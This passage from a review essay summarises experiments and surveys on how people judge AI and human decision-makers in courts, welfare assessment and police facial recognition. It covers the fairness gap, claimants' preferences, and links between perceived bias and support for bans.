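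The fifth experiment tested whether this applied only to punishment. A taxi had either run a woman over or rushed an injured woman to hospital, and the judge had to decide whether to punish or reward the company the evidence pointed to. Participants expected the computer to act more readily than the human in both cases, but the difference was larger for punishment (0.88 points) than for reward (0.50). They also expected a human judge to give more weight to a witness than to a statistic about the company's share of taxis, and a computer to treat the two alike. The sixth experiment found the same expectation, except among participants who saw a cartoon of the computer judge. English and colleagues suspect that the drawing made the story feel like fiction, where computers can think like people.

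These results don't show that participants believed AI was objective, because participants did not rate either judge's impartiality. A judge who acts on whatever the evidence indicates may sound impartial, but the evidence here was weak. With 85% odds, a judge who always rules against the company is wrong about one time in seven. English and colleagues suggest that people may think computers can't feel doubt, which holds many humans back from punishing on weak evidence. If so, a computer's lack of feeling makes it seem dangerous as well as neutral. Yang and Sundar's machine heuristic scale includes a similar label, "rigid".

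The expected indifference to the type of evidence especially matters for risk-assessment tools. A risk score is largely a statistic about people who resemble the defendant, much like the share of buses that are blue. The bus story copies an earlier experiment by the psychologist Gary Wells, in which 67% of participants would find against the company on a witness's word but only 8% on the statistic. People who share that reluctance to rely on statistics have a reason to object to risk scores even if they think the scores are free of prejudice. It may partly explain why Pew Research Center's respondents objected to parole scores on the grounds that every case is different, though participants in the bus experiments were not asked about real tools.

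### Why human judges seem fairer

Expecting a machine to be consistent doesn't make people see it as fairer than a judge. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this in two vignette experiments with samples of Americans matched to the national population. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail after police found marijuana in his car, or a light sentence after a bank teller died of a heart attack while he was robbing her. The man always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the decision-maker's reasoning.

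People rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided instead of a human. Chen and colleagues call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. The second experiment, in March 2021, had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. The gap there was 0.58 points.

Both procedural safeguards, a hearing and an interpretable decision, raised the ratings. In the second experiment, the hearing added 0.29 points and interpretability added 0.30. When the algorithm was the judge, John's hearing consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm then assessed his credibility and emotions. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so John or anyone else could work out how much each factor had counted, while an uninterpretable one came from a process too complex to describe simply.

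A hearing and an interpretable decision each helped the algorithm about as much as they helped the human judge. People therefore do not dismiss a hearing before a machine as meaningless, which is surprising if the point of a day in court is that another person listens. When the algorithm and the judge both provide the two safeguards, the gap between them stays about the same. The gap closed only when the algorithm gave John both safeguards and the human judge gave him neither. The two safeguards together are worth about 0.58 points, the same as the gap.

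Chen and colleagues see this as a practical opportunity, because some human proceedings don't include a hearing and a machine may be able to provide one more cheaply. They also recognise that a court could exploit it by holding long hearings that change nothing or giving comforting but false explanations. For regulators, the result supports requiring hearings and decisions people can understand, whether a human or a machine decides, but it is a weak argument for replacing judges who already provide both.

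To explain the gap, the researchers asked people whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts (thoroughness), how often its decisions were correct (accuracy), whether it understood John's perspective (understanding), and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to voice his arguments (voice). They used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. In the bail experiment, accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness for 27.3%, understanding for 12.0%, and voice for 2.0%.

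People do care about being heard, since having a hearing made the procedure seem fairer. The figure for voice is low because replacing the human with an algorithm apparently did little to change how far they thought John had been heard, so voice can't explain much of the difference between the two. The replacement did change their confidence that the decision was correct and complete.

This is the experiments' most useful finding on neutrality, but also their least direct. None of the four beliefs was about whether a judge is prejudiced. Respondents who thought the algorithm or human judges were biased might have given them low accuracy scores, which we can't separate from ordinary doubts about competence. The percentages also depend on the untestable assumption that no unmeasured trait affects both the four beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities,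 but general unease about computers could still lower every answer.

They suggest that the gap could shrink or reverse once people see that algorithms are more accurate. That may happen, but the vignettes had already described the algorithm and the human judge in the same words, as able to predict flight and further offences "to a very high degree of accuracy". People still tended to think the algorithm was less accurate. A government that publishes good accuracy figures might not be believed either.

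The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but the differences between these could easily be chance. Castelo's work on task objectivity would predict a much smaller gap for a refund over a smudged camera lens than for a manslaughter sentence. The gap was smallest for the refund and largest for sentencing, so the theory may be right about courts, but the first experiment was too small to tell.

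### Choosing between decision-makers with known error rates

Bansak and Paulson's *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* comes closest to measuring belief and choice in the same people. In their conjoint experiment, about 9,000 Americans chose between pairs of decision-makers for pretrial release and for bank loans. Each profile showed whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, along with three performance figures. For pretrial release, these were the crime rate among defendants and the false-positive rates for white and minority defendants. A false positive is a defendant treated as a risk who would not have committed a crime. For loans, the default rate replaced the crime rate.

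The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the two false-positive rates, the same kind of disparity that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS. On average, respondents considered this difference but didn't give it high priority. They must therefore have based their choices more on the other figures, which describe how well the decision-maker performs. The results were similar for release decisions and loans, and people held algorithms to essentially the same standards as humans.

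This seems to conflict with polls in which many Americans say the courts are unjust. But the two results come from different people answering different questions, so they don't prove that anyone is inconsistent. Equal error rates are also only one idea of fairness. Suppose one decision-maker wrongly detains 20% of harmless defendants in both groups, and another wrongly detains 10% of harmless white defendants and 18% of harmless minority defendants. Someone who cares a great deal about justice might choose the second, because it wrongly detains a smaller share of each group even though it is less equal. Respondents in the experiment could also have missed the disparity, since they had to compare the two rates to see it. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that the public supports algorithms mainly because they promise equal treatment. People may care more about reducing crime and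 wrongful detentions.

People preferred human decision-makers on average when performance was held constant, but there were two groups of roughly equal size. One group believed that humans perform better in the real world and preferred humans, while the other believed that algorithms perform better and preferred algorithms, though slightly less strongly.

Oddly, these beliefs mattered even though the profiles stated how well each decision-maker performed. Respondents may have doubted the figures or thought they left something out. Alternatively, a general liking for people or for machines may have produced both the beliefs and the choices. The researchers didn't vary the beliefs, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. "Performs better" is also broader than "has no prejudices", so the experiment directly tests whether beliefs about performance go with choices but provides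 only indirect evidence about perceived objectivity.

### AI as an adviser to judges and jurors

Real courts mostly use AI to advise a person who decides, an arrangement that the experiments described so far leave out. *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports an online survey of 1,800 Americans, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and white respondents. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the AI tool alone. Respondents picked words from a list to describe what they had read, and their score rose by one point for each positive word, such as "honesty", and fell by one for each negative word, such as "biased". Respondents also answered questions about legitimacy and procedural justice (the fairness of the process).

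| What the judge relied on | Word score | Legitimacy (1–5) | Procedural justice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 7.20 | 3.32 | 3.44 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 5.59 | 3.24 | 3.35 |
| An AI tool alone | 1.41 | 3.14 | 3.21 |

On every measure, scores fell less than half as much when the judge also used their own expertise as when the judge relied on AI alone. The legitimacy and procedural justice scores changed little in absolute terms, probably because most of the questions were about judges in general, such as whether "judges are fair and impartial". Reading about one judge who uses software presumably affects opinions of that judge more than opinions of the whole profession, and the word score, which describes the particular case, did fall steeply.

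The scores went down when AI was introduced. They would probably have gone up if most people thought AI was more neutral than judges and cared mainly about neutrality. This is only indirect evidence against a strong effect of perceived objectivity, because the researchers asked how much people trusted AI tools in the justice system, not whether they thought the tools were unbiased. Some respondents who added comments worried about bias in the data or the programming. Others had different objections. One wrote, "AI can't determine any human side of any case."

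People chose more negative words to describe judges who used AI in sentencing than those who used it for bail, but AI's effect on legitimacy and procedural justice didn't differ significantly between the two. Fine and colleagues connect the difference in word choice with earlier research in which people were more open to AI for tasks that involve less discretion, such as setting fines and fees.

In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and decide the sentence as well as the verdict. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments from December 2023 in which people imagined this role in a murder case. They learned that an experienced judge and an AI trained on a great deal of case law had the same information about the defendant, but one recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence.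 Participants then gave their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

It made no significant difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended prison, although the researchers had expected people to side with the judge when the case called for compassion, for example when a woman had killed a husband who regularly beat her. The defendant's circumstances mattered far more. In the first experiment, the average was 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for a woman who killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. The second experiment, about a man who killed his mother, had the same pattern.

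Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. They suggest two possible reasons, but measured neither. People may value objectivity highly in criminal trials and see AI as objective, which offsets their usual aversion to algorithms, or they may be familiar with ChatGPT. Participants could also simply have ignored both opinions and decided for themselves. Because the judge and the AI always disagreed, this would produce the same results as giving both opinions equal weight, and there was no group without advice to distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also excluded about half of the participants (948 of 1,735 in the first experiment and 871 of 1,731 in the second) for getting at least one factual question about the story wrong, so the results describe unusually attentive readers.

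Other experiments they review had conflicting results. In the Netherlands, 958 people rated automated decisions as more useful than human experts' in important judicial matters. In a study of divorce cases, people trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take their case to one. In Watamura's earlier work, people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when it showed empathy towards the defendant. Similarly, Schenk found in Switzerland that empathy did more than consistency to make it seem permissible for an AI to convict people.

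### Race and experience of the courts

Some of the 2023 results fit the idea that distrust of human officials makes machines more appealing. Among Black respondents, 79% knew someone whom a court had treated unfairly, compared with 68% of Hispanic respondents and 58% of respondents overall. The Harris Poll also reported that a majority of people whom the justice system had mistreated, particularly Black and Hispanic people, would take their chances with an AI judge, but the press release doesn't include the percentage.

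The 2025 experiment offers weaker support for this than its abstract suggests. The abstract states that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than white and Hispanic participants did. Black respondents did give higher legitimacy ratings (3.30, against 3.21 for white and 3.19 for Hispanic respondents), but those averages include ratings of judges who used no AI. The effect of introducing AI did not differ significantly between the groups for the word score, legitimacy or procedural justice overall, although for procedural justice the combined effect of race and AI differed between bail and sentencing. A judge's use of AI therefore seems to have lowered approval among Black respondents roughly as much as among others.

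Fine and colleagues found that people who thought judges trust AI tended to trust it more themselves, and that this relationship was significantly stronger among Black than among white respondents. Perhaps a judge's confidence in a tool reassures people, or perhaps people who already trust AI assume that judges do too. The researchers didn't vary the judges' confidence, so both explanations remain possible.

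The 2018 finding that most Black Americans expected an automated parole score to be unfair still stands. People can imagine that a hypothetical AI judge would have the fairness they have missed in court, whereas a parole score is a specific tool. Polls about AI judges will probably overstate Black Americans' support for automated parole scores.

### Impartiality and the authority to punish

Most voters accept some uses of AI in the courts but not others, and support is much broader when the AI has no power over the outcome of a case. In December 2024, the National Center for State Courts told voters that some courts were considering AI to increase efficiency, and asked whether their own state's courts should use it for various tasks. Majorities supported using it to explain legal jargon in plain language (71%), translate documents (64%), transcribe proceedings (64%) and answer common questions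 through a chatbot (63%). Among people who had been involved in a criminal case, 80% supported the plain-language explanations. These questions didn't ask voters to trust AI to be fair, so the answers are little evidence of how belief in AI's neutrality affects support.

Legal theory gives a reason why even a perfectly impartial machine might lack the authority to punish. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that court decisions are distinctive because the people they affect can take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In Chen and colleagues' account of Fuller, if a machine can't respond to reasons, its rulings are not really adjudication, however accurate or unbiased they are. Jeremy Waldron similarly holds that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On this view, a defendant who accepts that the software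 has no prejudice against him can still object that nobody with the standing to punish him has considered his case.

Others argue that authority depends on performance. *Algorithms in the court* quotes Kim and Phillips, who argue that a robot would have to "earn its legitimacy as a moral regulator" by showing that it can make fair decisions. The public seems to hold some of both views. People valued having a hearing before an algorithm, which suggests that a machine can provide at least part of what Fuller and Waldron want, or that people will settle for the appearance of it. But the word score fell steeply when a judge relied on AI alone, which suggests that many people still want a person to make the decision.

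Perceived objectivity probably explains only a minority of the support for AI judges, although none of these studies measured the share. Schenk's study gives the most direct estimate, a modest effect for consistency, which is just one part of objectivity. Beliefs about whether AI gets decisions right appear to matter more in both American experiments that measured them. Many people in the 2023 poll thought that AI could counter bias but did not want to face an AI judge. Few people would accept a judge they thought was prejudiced against them, so believing that AI is neutral may be close to necessary for wanting it on the bench, but it is clearly not sufficient.

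## Do people who think AI is neutral want it deciding benefits?

Almost three times as many Britons expect AI to discriminate less than welfare officers as expect it to discriminate more, but most Britons are still concerned about using it to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Both findings come from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on a survey it ran with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. For each of eight uses of AI, 3,513 UK residents rated how beneficial and how concerning it was, then ticked any number of specific benefits and concerns from a list.

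When asked about using AI to assess welfare eligibility, 39% of respondents ticked that it would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate against some groups, and 14% that it would be more likely to. But 59% were concerned about this use, and only 47% thought it beneficial. The most common concerns, at 60% each, were that AI would be worse than officers at taking account of individual circumstances and that officers would rely on it too heavily. More than half also worried that it would be hard to understand how the system reached its decisions (54%) or to work out who was responsible for a mistake (52%). Discrimination was the least common of the ten concerns listed, so persuading people that the software is unbiased would not address the concerns they mentioned most.

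This is indirect evidence about the link between belief and preference, because the published results don't show how concerned the 39% were. The totals don't show this either. The 39% and the 59% add up to 98%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. At least 47% ticked neither statement about discrimination, so about half the public may have no firm view on whether AI would be more neutral than an officer. Only 18% had heard of this use of AI before, so most respondents were reacting to a short description.

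Concern about AI in welfare assessment was lower in the previous survey, at 44% in 2022/23. The institute treats the comparison as indicative because the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland and the samples differed. The newest British figures are about public services in general. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a December 2025 poll of more than 2,000 adults for the charity Nesta, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI is dangerous and should not be used there. The second statement combines two claims, so people who think AI is dangerous but would still use it to process benefits could not answer accurately.

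### Less fair, but not more biased

*Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes an American experiment that helps show whether bias is what bothers people. Respondents read scenarios about hiring and unemployment in which either a human or an algorithm made the same decision. They judged whether the process was fair, accurate, transparent and biased, and said whether they would take legal action over an unfair decision.

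Respondents judged algorithms more harshly than humans for identical decisions, which the researchers call the algorithmic penalty. They were more likely to see the algorithm's decisions as unfair, error-prone and opaque, but they did not consistently rate either the algorithm or the human as more biased. If the machine heuristic had led most people to assume that software is free of prejudice, they should have rated the algorithm as less biased.

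For decisions of this kind, the experiment is about as close as the evidence comes to a direct test, because the same people rated both bias and fairness. If people thought the human and the algorithm were about equally biased, beliefs about bias can't explain the average penalty. They could still explain differences between individuals, since respondents who thought the algorithm unbiased may well have judged it more favourably than others did, even if the averages don't show it.

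The British survey found a clear advantage for AI on discrimination, but the American experiment found none. This may be partly because the British question named the welfare officer as the alternative. In Stoeckel's hiring study, people worried less about AI's bias after thinking about human recruiters. The countries and the wording also differ, so this explanation is only a guess.

Non-Hispanic white respondents penalised algorithms more heavily than minority respondents did on fairness, accuracy and transparency. This fits the idea that people with more reason to distrust officials are readier to accept a machine. But that idea would predict the largest difference on bias, where the difference was very small and in the opposite direction.

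Treyger and colleagues found little sign that people give up when a machine refuses them, whether because they assume it must be right or because nobody seems responsible. Respondents were slightly more likely to say they would take legal action when the problematic decision came from an algorithm. But saying so in a survey is easier than suing over a refused benefit, which takes time and money that many claimants don't have. The researchers think this willingness could help lawsuits serve as a check on algorithms if the law gives people a clear right to contest the decisions. They also suggest that the public might back rules that apply before an office deploys a system. They infer both points from how people reacted to the scenarios.

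### Helping people and punishing them

The political scientist Shir Raviv studied which decisions people are willing to hand over to algorithms in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, a 2025 *Journal of Politics* article based on a series of experiments in a national US survey. People accepted algorithms more readily for decisions meant to assist someone than for decisions meant to sanction them, and more readily for inferences about groups than for inferences about individuals. The results held across a range of policy areas. According to Columbia's Data Science Institute, where Raviv was a postdoctoral researcher, Americans strongly oppose relying on AI in decisions about punishment.

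Court uses of AI mostly fall on the unpopular side of both distinctions, since a risk score is an inference about one defendant and can lead to his detention. Benefits offices do work on both sides of each. The examples below illustrate Raviv's two distinctions but do not come from her experiments.

| | Inference about a group | Inference about an individual |
|---|---|---|
| **Assists** | Estimating which districts need more caseworkers | Judging whether an applicant qualifies for housing aid |
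| **Sanctions** | Estimating which areas need more fraud inspections | Judging whether a claimant is probably cheating |

If Raviv is right, the task in the top left should be the easiest to automate with public consent and the one in the bottom right the hardest. But an office can move from one task to another without changing much, because it can use the same income and address records to decide who is entitled to help and to find files that look odd. The Dutch student-grant score picked out suspects within a programme meant to assist people, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal also grew out of a scheme to help families. A press release on the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft describes a city that suspended a welfare system after critics objected that people had no effective way to contest the suspicion it cast on them.

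This makes polls about "AI in welfare" hard to interpret, because one respondent may picture a quicker payment and another an accusation of fraud. A government could also win support for a system by describing it as a way to pay people sooner, then use it to detect fraud, even though support for quicker payments would be poor evidence of support for fraud detection.

One plausible reason the purpose matters so much is who bears the harm of a mistake. If software wrongly grants a benefit, all taxpayers share the loss, whereas a wrongful accusation falls on one person. The preference for group inferences also fits the bus experiments, where people expected human judges to be reluctant to hold one company responsible based on a statistic. Neither explanation has much to do with prejudice. The software doesn't become more biased when an office uses it to refuse money instead of granting it, so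 if people call the first use unfair and the second fair, they must be judging something besides the software's neutrality.

The British survey contains some evidence against a simple version of the theory. Of the eight uses, police facial recognition was the one most often considered beneficial (91%), though it singles out individuals and can lead to their arrest. 39% were concerned about it, 20 points fewer than for welfare eligibility. Predicting cancer from a scan is also an inference about an individual, and 86% thought it beneficial. Perhaps people saw facial recognition as protection from criminals and didn't imagine the police looking for them. Among Black respondents, 57% were concerned. The survey had no experimental comparison, and the uses differ in many ways besides purpose, so it can't refute Raviv's result. But it suggests that people's reactions depend on whether they expect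 the AI to be used on them.

### Losing control to a system that works well

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined a concern that applies to both helpful and punitive uses of AI. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in a British online sample. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, about tax, welfare and bail, and was randomly shown one of five versions of each.

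In the first version, human officials did the work, as they do now. In the second, AI handled routine tasks and brought tangible benefits. The other three repeated this favourable account, and each added a paragraph about one risk. One warned that the government could come to depend on AI and lose the staff and skills needed to go back (dependency). Another said that people might not be able to challenge the AI's decisions fully (contestability). The last said that the system is hard to see into and raised concerns about data privacy (assessability). After each description, participants rated their trust in the government and their sense that the country was losing control over important decisions. They also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about the same.

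The favourable account raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, from 4.14 in the human version, and this effect appeared in all three policy areas. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45% to 23%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that limited, useful automation had largely met the demand for AI.

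The rise in trust is hard to attribute to AI. The favourable version introduced AI and better service together, so people may have been responding to the better service, whoever provided it. The loss of control is more convincing because it appeared even though the service was better.

The three warnings had similar effects. Each raised the sense of lost control much further, to about 5.4, and lowered trust in government below its level in the human version. Between 66% and 71% then wanted less AI, although they had also read about the benefits. In a trial run with 301 people, the researchers checked that the warnings changed the intended beliefs. For example, people who read that AI decisions are hard to contest agreed less that they could effectively challenge the state if it treated them unfairly.

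The warnings described the risks as real, so the experiment shows what happens if people come to believe that an AI system can't be challenged or withdrawn. It doesn't show how many people believe that now. It also didn't test adding a government safeguard, such as an independent appeal, so the results can't show whether one would restore people's sense of control.

Nobody in the experiment rated AI's neutrality, so any link to it is an inference. Believing that AI is neutral probably would not remove this objection, though, because the warnings were about what people can do after a system decides, not how it treats the cases in front of it. If an office has the wrong income on file for a claimant, the software may treat her exactly as it would treat anyone else with that income. Even without any prejudice, she has reason to want an appeal, because she needs to find out why it refused her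 and needs somebody with the power to correct the record.

People who are sure the software is impartial may see less point in paying for an appeals process than people who have received a wrong decision. None of the studies covered here tests this.

*What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, a conjoint experiment on American attitudes, tested safeguards by having participants rate proposals for algorithms in government. Explaining decisions, giving people notice, offering a hearing and keeping a human involved all made the proposals more acceptable. The policy area had the largest effect on how fair and acceptable a proposal seemed, while accuracy had the largest effect on how efficient it seemed, so an accurate algorithm can look efficient without looking much fairer.

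### What claimants want

Most people who answer polls about welfare software will never have their own claim decided by it. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who claim benefits with people who don't, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

The first study, in February 2022, had 987 American participants, a fifth of whom said they were claiming benefits. About half the participants answered for themselves. They compared public servants, who took eight weeks, with 36 AI systems that were one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more people. For each system, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for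 each week saved.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, scoring 5.9 points lower on average. The gap varied from almost nothing to about 13 points, and was widest when the AI was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate. In the second study, 1,462 people in Britain answered similar questions about Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. About half of them were receiving it. The gap was almost the same, at 5.7 points.

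These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and many claimants must be keener on AI than many non-claimants. Non-claimants weren't enthusiastic either. In the British study, people leaned slightly towards public servants even when the AI system was exactly as fast and accurate, with an average of 45.4. In Chugunova and Luhan's game, by contrast, most of the players, who were nearly all students, chose the algorithm.

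These results don't measure perceived objectivity, because the researchers told people about speed and errors but not about bias. All the errors were wrongful rejections. In Raviv's terms, a programme that assists people also risked penalising them by mistake, and claimants had the most reason to notice that risk. These data can't show whether claimants dislike AI because they think it is biased or despite thinking it is neutral.

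The third study partly addresses this question. In December 2024, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems, with no human option. Claimants gave slightly less weight to accuracy than non-claimants did (9%) and about half as much weight to speed. Governments usually promote these systems by promising faster decisions, which seem to matter less to the people who would receive them. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise.

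The British study found little evidence that a right to appeal makes people more willing to use AI. Participants who were told that claimants could appeal a rejection to a public servant believed more strongly that an appeal was possible, but their willingness to use AI did not change significantly. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, however, 65% said that procedures for appealing AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI.

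These results can both be right. People may choose appeals when a survey offers them as an option, but care more about avoiding errors when faced with a system that wrongly rejects 15% more claimants. Even a successful appeal can leave a family without the money for months. People may also treat a right of appeal as a minimum, which would explain why Wuttke and colleagues found a large loss of trust when an appeal seemed unavailable, while Dong and colleagues found no clear gain from mentioning one. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. For policy, the safer reading is that a right of appeal may prevent a loss of support but do little to increase it.

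### Whose opinion counts

A nationally representative poll counts every adult equally, and claimants are a minority of adults. In the American sample, claimants were 21% of those who answered for themselves, and their average was 5.9 points below the non-claimants'. The overall average was therefore only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A benefits system designed around the overall average would mostly follow the preferences of people who don't claim benefits.

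That might matter less if non-claimants understood what claimants want. Dong and colleagues tested this by asking the other half of each sample to answer from the opposite group's point of view. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points, slightly more than the real gap between the groups, so they seem to have assumed that claimants think much as they do. American claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

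In Britain the researchers paid people a small bonus for each accurate guess. Claimants' guesses were then off by only 0.9 points on average, but non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points. Having claimed other benefits in the past, knowing a claimant or expecting to claim soon made no detectable difference. A voter who supports automation because she thinks it will help people on benefits may therefore be wrong about what they would choose.

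The Ada Lovelace Institute found a similar pattern when it compared people by income instead of benefit claims. In its survey, people on low incomes were more likely to think the concerns about most of the eight AI uses outweighed the benefits, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, ethnicity and other characteristics. 71% of Black respondents were concerned about using AI to assess welfare eligibility, compared with 59% of the public. But the survey included only 198 Black respondents, and their more negative balance of benefit and concern across the eight uses was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Half of the public said their views aren't represented in decisions about AI.

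Taxpayers have a legitimate say in this because they pay for the benefits and the officials, and an office that wastes money on slow processing has less to give out. But an error affects them little, while it may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. The risk is political as well as moral, since participants in the British study who disliked a particular AI system also tended to expect its use to lower their trust in the government.

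Instead of relying on a single average, governments could survey enough claimants to report their answers separately, as the British study did. They could also involve claimants in choosing the error rate before the software goes into use. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design. If claimants and taxpayers then disagree about how many wrongful rejections a faster decision is worth, ministers would at least have to say openly whose preference they followed.

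## Do people who doubt AI's neutrality want bans?

In a German survey about police facial recognition, people who expected the system to discriminate were much more likely than others to want it banned, though that doesn't mean most of them did. The survey comes closest to a direct test because it measured both the belief and support for specific rules in the same people. The rest of the evidence is less direct, and much of it measures how risky people think AI is, which is a broader worry than bias. It suggests that support for using AI and support for regulating it are separate attitudes, and that many people who like AI also want strict rules for it.

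### A direct test on police facial recognition

Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 German citizens in June and July 2023 about software that identifies people from a distance, mostly by comparing faces in video footage with a database. Police forces want to use it to find criminals and missing people, while critics say it invades privacy and discriminates. At the time, EU lawmakers were negotiating how far the AI Act should restrict it.

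Respondents used a five-point scale to rate five statements about discrimination, for example that the technology systematically disadvantages certain groups. They also rated their support for three rules. One was a ban. Another would require police to hire an independent testing company, such as the organisations that inspect German cars, to examine a system's dangers before introducing it. The third would require police to list each system, and how it works, in a public database.

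| Rule | Extra support for each extra point of perceived discrimination | Standardised link |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0.54 points | 0.41 |
| Independent testing before use | 0.16 points | 0.12 |
| Public register | 0.26 points | 0.15 |

The standardised link shows how many standard deviations support rises when perceived discrimination rises by one standard deviation. All the estimates control for trust, age, gender and several other characteristics. By these estimates, someone at the top of the discrimination scale would rate their support for a ban about 2.2 points higher than someone at the bottom, over half the length of the support scale. For independent testing, the difference would be only about 0.65 points.

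Kieslich and Lünich think it plausible that people who expect discrimination, a serious human-rights concern, prefer an outright ban to a milder rule. Testing may also appeal both to people who doubt AI's neutrality and to people who trust it. Doubters may hope a test will expose bias, while people who trust the system may expect it to pass. The question was about a system's dangers in general, so people who think the software is fair could still want it checked for errors or security holes.

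The results for trust in AI fit this second explanation. The survey measured trust by asking respondents to rate statements, such as that AI's decisions are reliable. Those who trusted AI more were less likely to want a ban (a standardised link of −0.18), but trust was not significantly linked to support for testing or registration. If public trust in AI rose, support for bans would probably fall and support for the other two rules would barely change, though this is an inference because the researchers surveyed people only once.

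Trust in the police was more strongly linked to opposing a ban (−0.25) than trust in AI was. In the researchers' model, perceived discrimination accounted for about 45% of that link: people who trusted the police expected less discrimination and so had less reason to want a ban. The survey's statements were about what happens when somebody uses the technology, so a respondent could agree with them because she distrusts the officers who choose where to point the cameras, even if she thinks the software treats every face alike. The survey therefore tests doubts about police use of AI directly, and perceived objectivity slightly less directly.

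In an experiment within the survey, each respondent read about police scanning faces either live or afterwards, and either to catch criminals or to secure public events. Neither the timing nor the purpose significantly changed support for any of the rules, although the AI Act treats live scanning much more strictly than later analysis. Support for a ban differed by 0.01 points between live and later scanning, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 points either way, so a large effect is unlikely. Kieslich and Lünich could not tell whether people had missed the distinction or thought both uses equally risky. The result doesn't contradict Raviv's finding that purpose matters, because both purposes here were about security rather than helping an individual.

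The evidence linking doubt to support for bans has several limits. The respondents came from a volunteer panel that doesn't represent the German population. They responded to the five statements about discrimination before giving their views on the rules, which may have brought discrimination to mind. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people who already want a ban have a motive to agree that the technology is discriminatory. Political engagement may also encourage both views. People who had heard of the AI Act were more supportive of a ban, partly because they expected more discrimination.

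People who said that others often treated them with less respect, or threatened or harassed them, were not significantly more likely to want a ban overall. The questions covered mistreatment of any kind, so this result doesn't show what Germans who have experienced racial profiling want. But it is a reason not to assume that people who have been treated badly will be the strongest supporters of a ban.

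### Why many doubters stop short of a ban

People can doubt a system's fairness and still support its use, as American opinion on police facial recognition shows. Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* (2022) reports that about half of Black adults thought the police would definitely use the technology to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more often than others. Only around one in five thought it would make policing fairer. Yet majorities in all the racial and ethnic groups, including Black adults, favoured police using it to monitor protests, so the Black adults in favour must have included people who did not expect it to make policing fairer.

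Not expecting fairer policing is a weak form of doubt, since some of these people may have expected no change in fairness. Pew Research Center also found that majorities of Americans thought widespread use of the technology would probably help to solve crimes and find missing people. For some respondents, these benefits presumably outweighed any unfairness they expected.

Safeguards seem to reassure people less in the group with the most reason for doubt. Black adults were less likely than white or Hispanic adults to say that certain conditions would make police use of facial recognition more acceptable. This is consistent with the German result, in which people who expected discrimination leaned much more towards a ban than towards milder rules. A newer American survey, Morning Consult (2025), covered acceptance but not conditions. It asked 2,202 registered voters in August 2025 which organisations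 should be able to use facial recognition, and government uses won the most approval. We can't tell from this result whether the voters who approved thought the technology was fair.

Local officials, who help decide whether to buy these systems, have similar doubts. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) reports a survey of 690 American local officials from October 2020. Officials who worried more about bias in algorithms were less supportive of all nine listed uses of AI, including facial recognition of criminal suspects, prison sentencing and hiring. No other factor in the analysis, such as age, party or experience with AI, predicted support for all nine.

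The list also included planning for natural disasters and monitoring military targets, where discrimination between social groups is a less obvious danger. Worry about bias may therefore partly reflect a general wariness of AI. Officials who worry about bias may also see it everywhere. Either way, Horowitz and Kahn measured support for deployment, not bans. An official can vote against buying a sentencing tool without wanting a law that forbids other counties to buy one.

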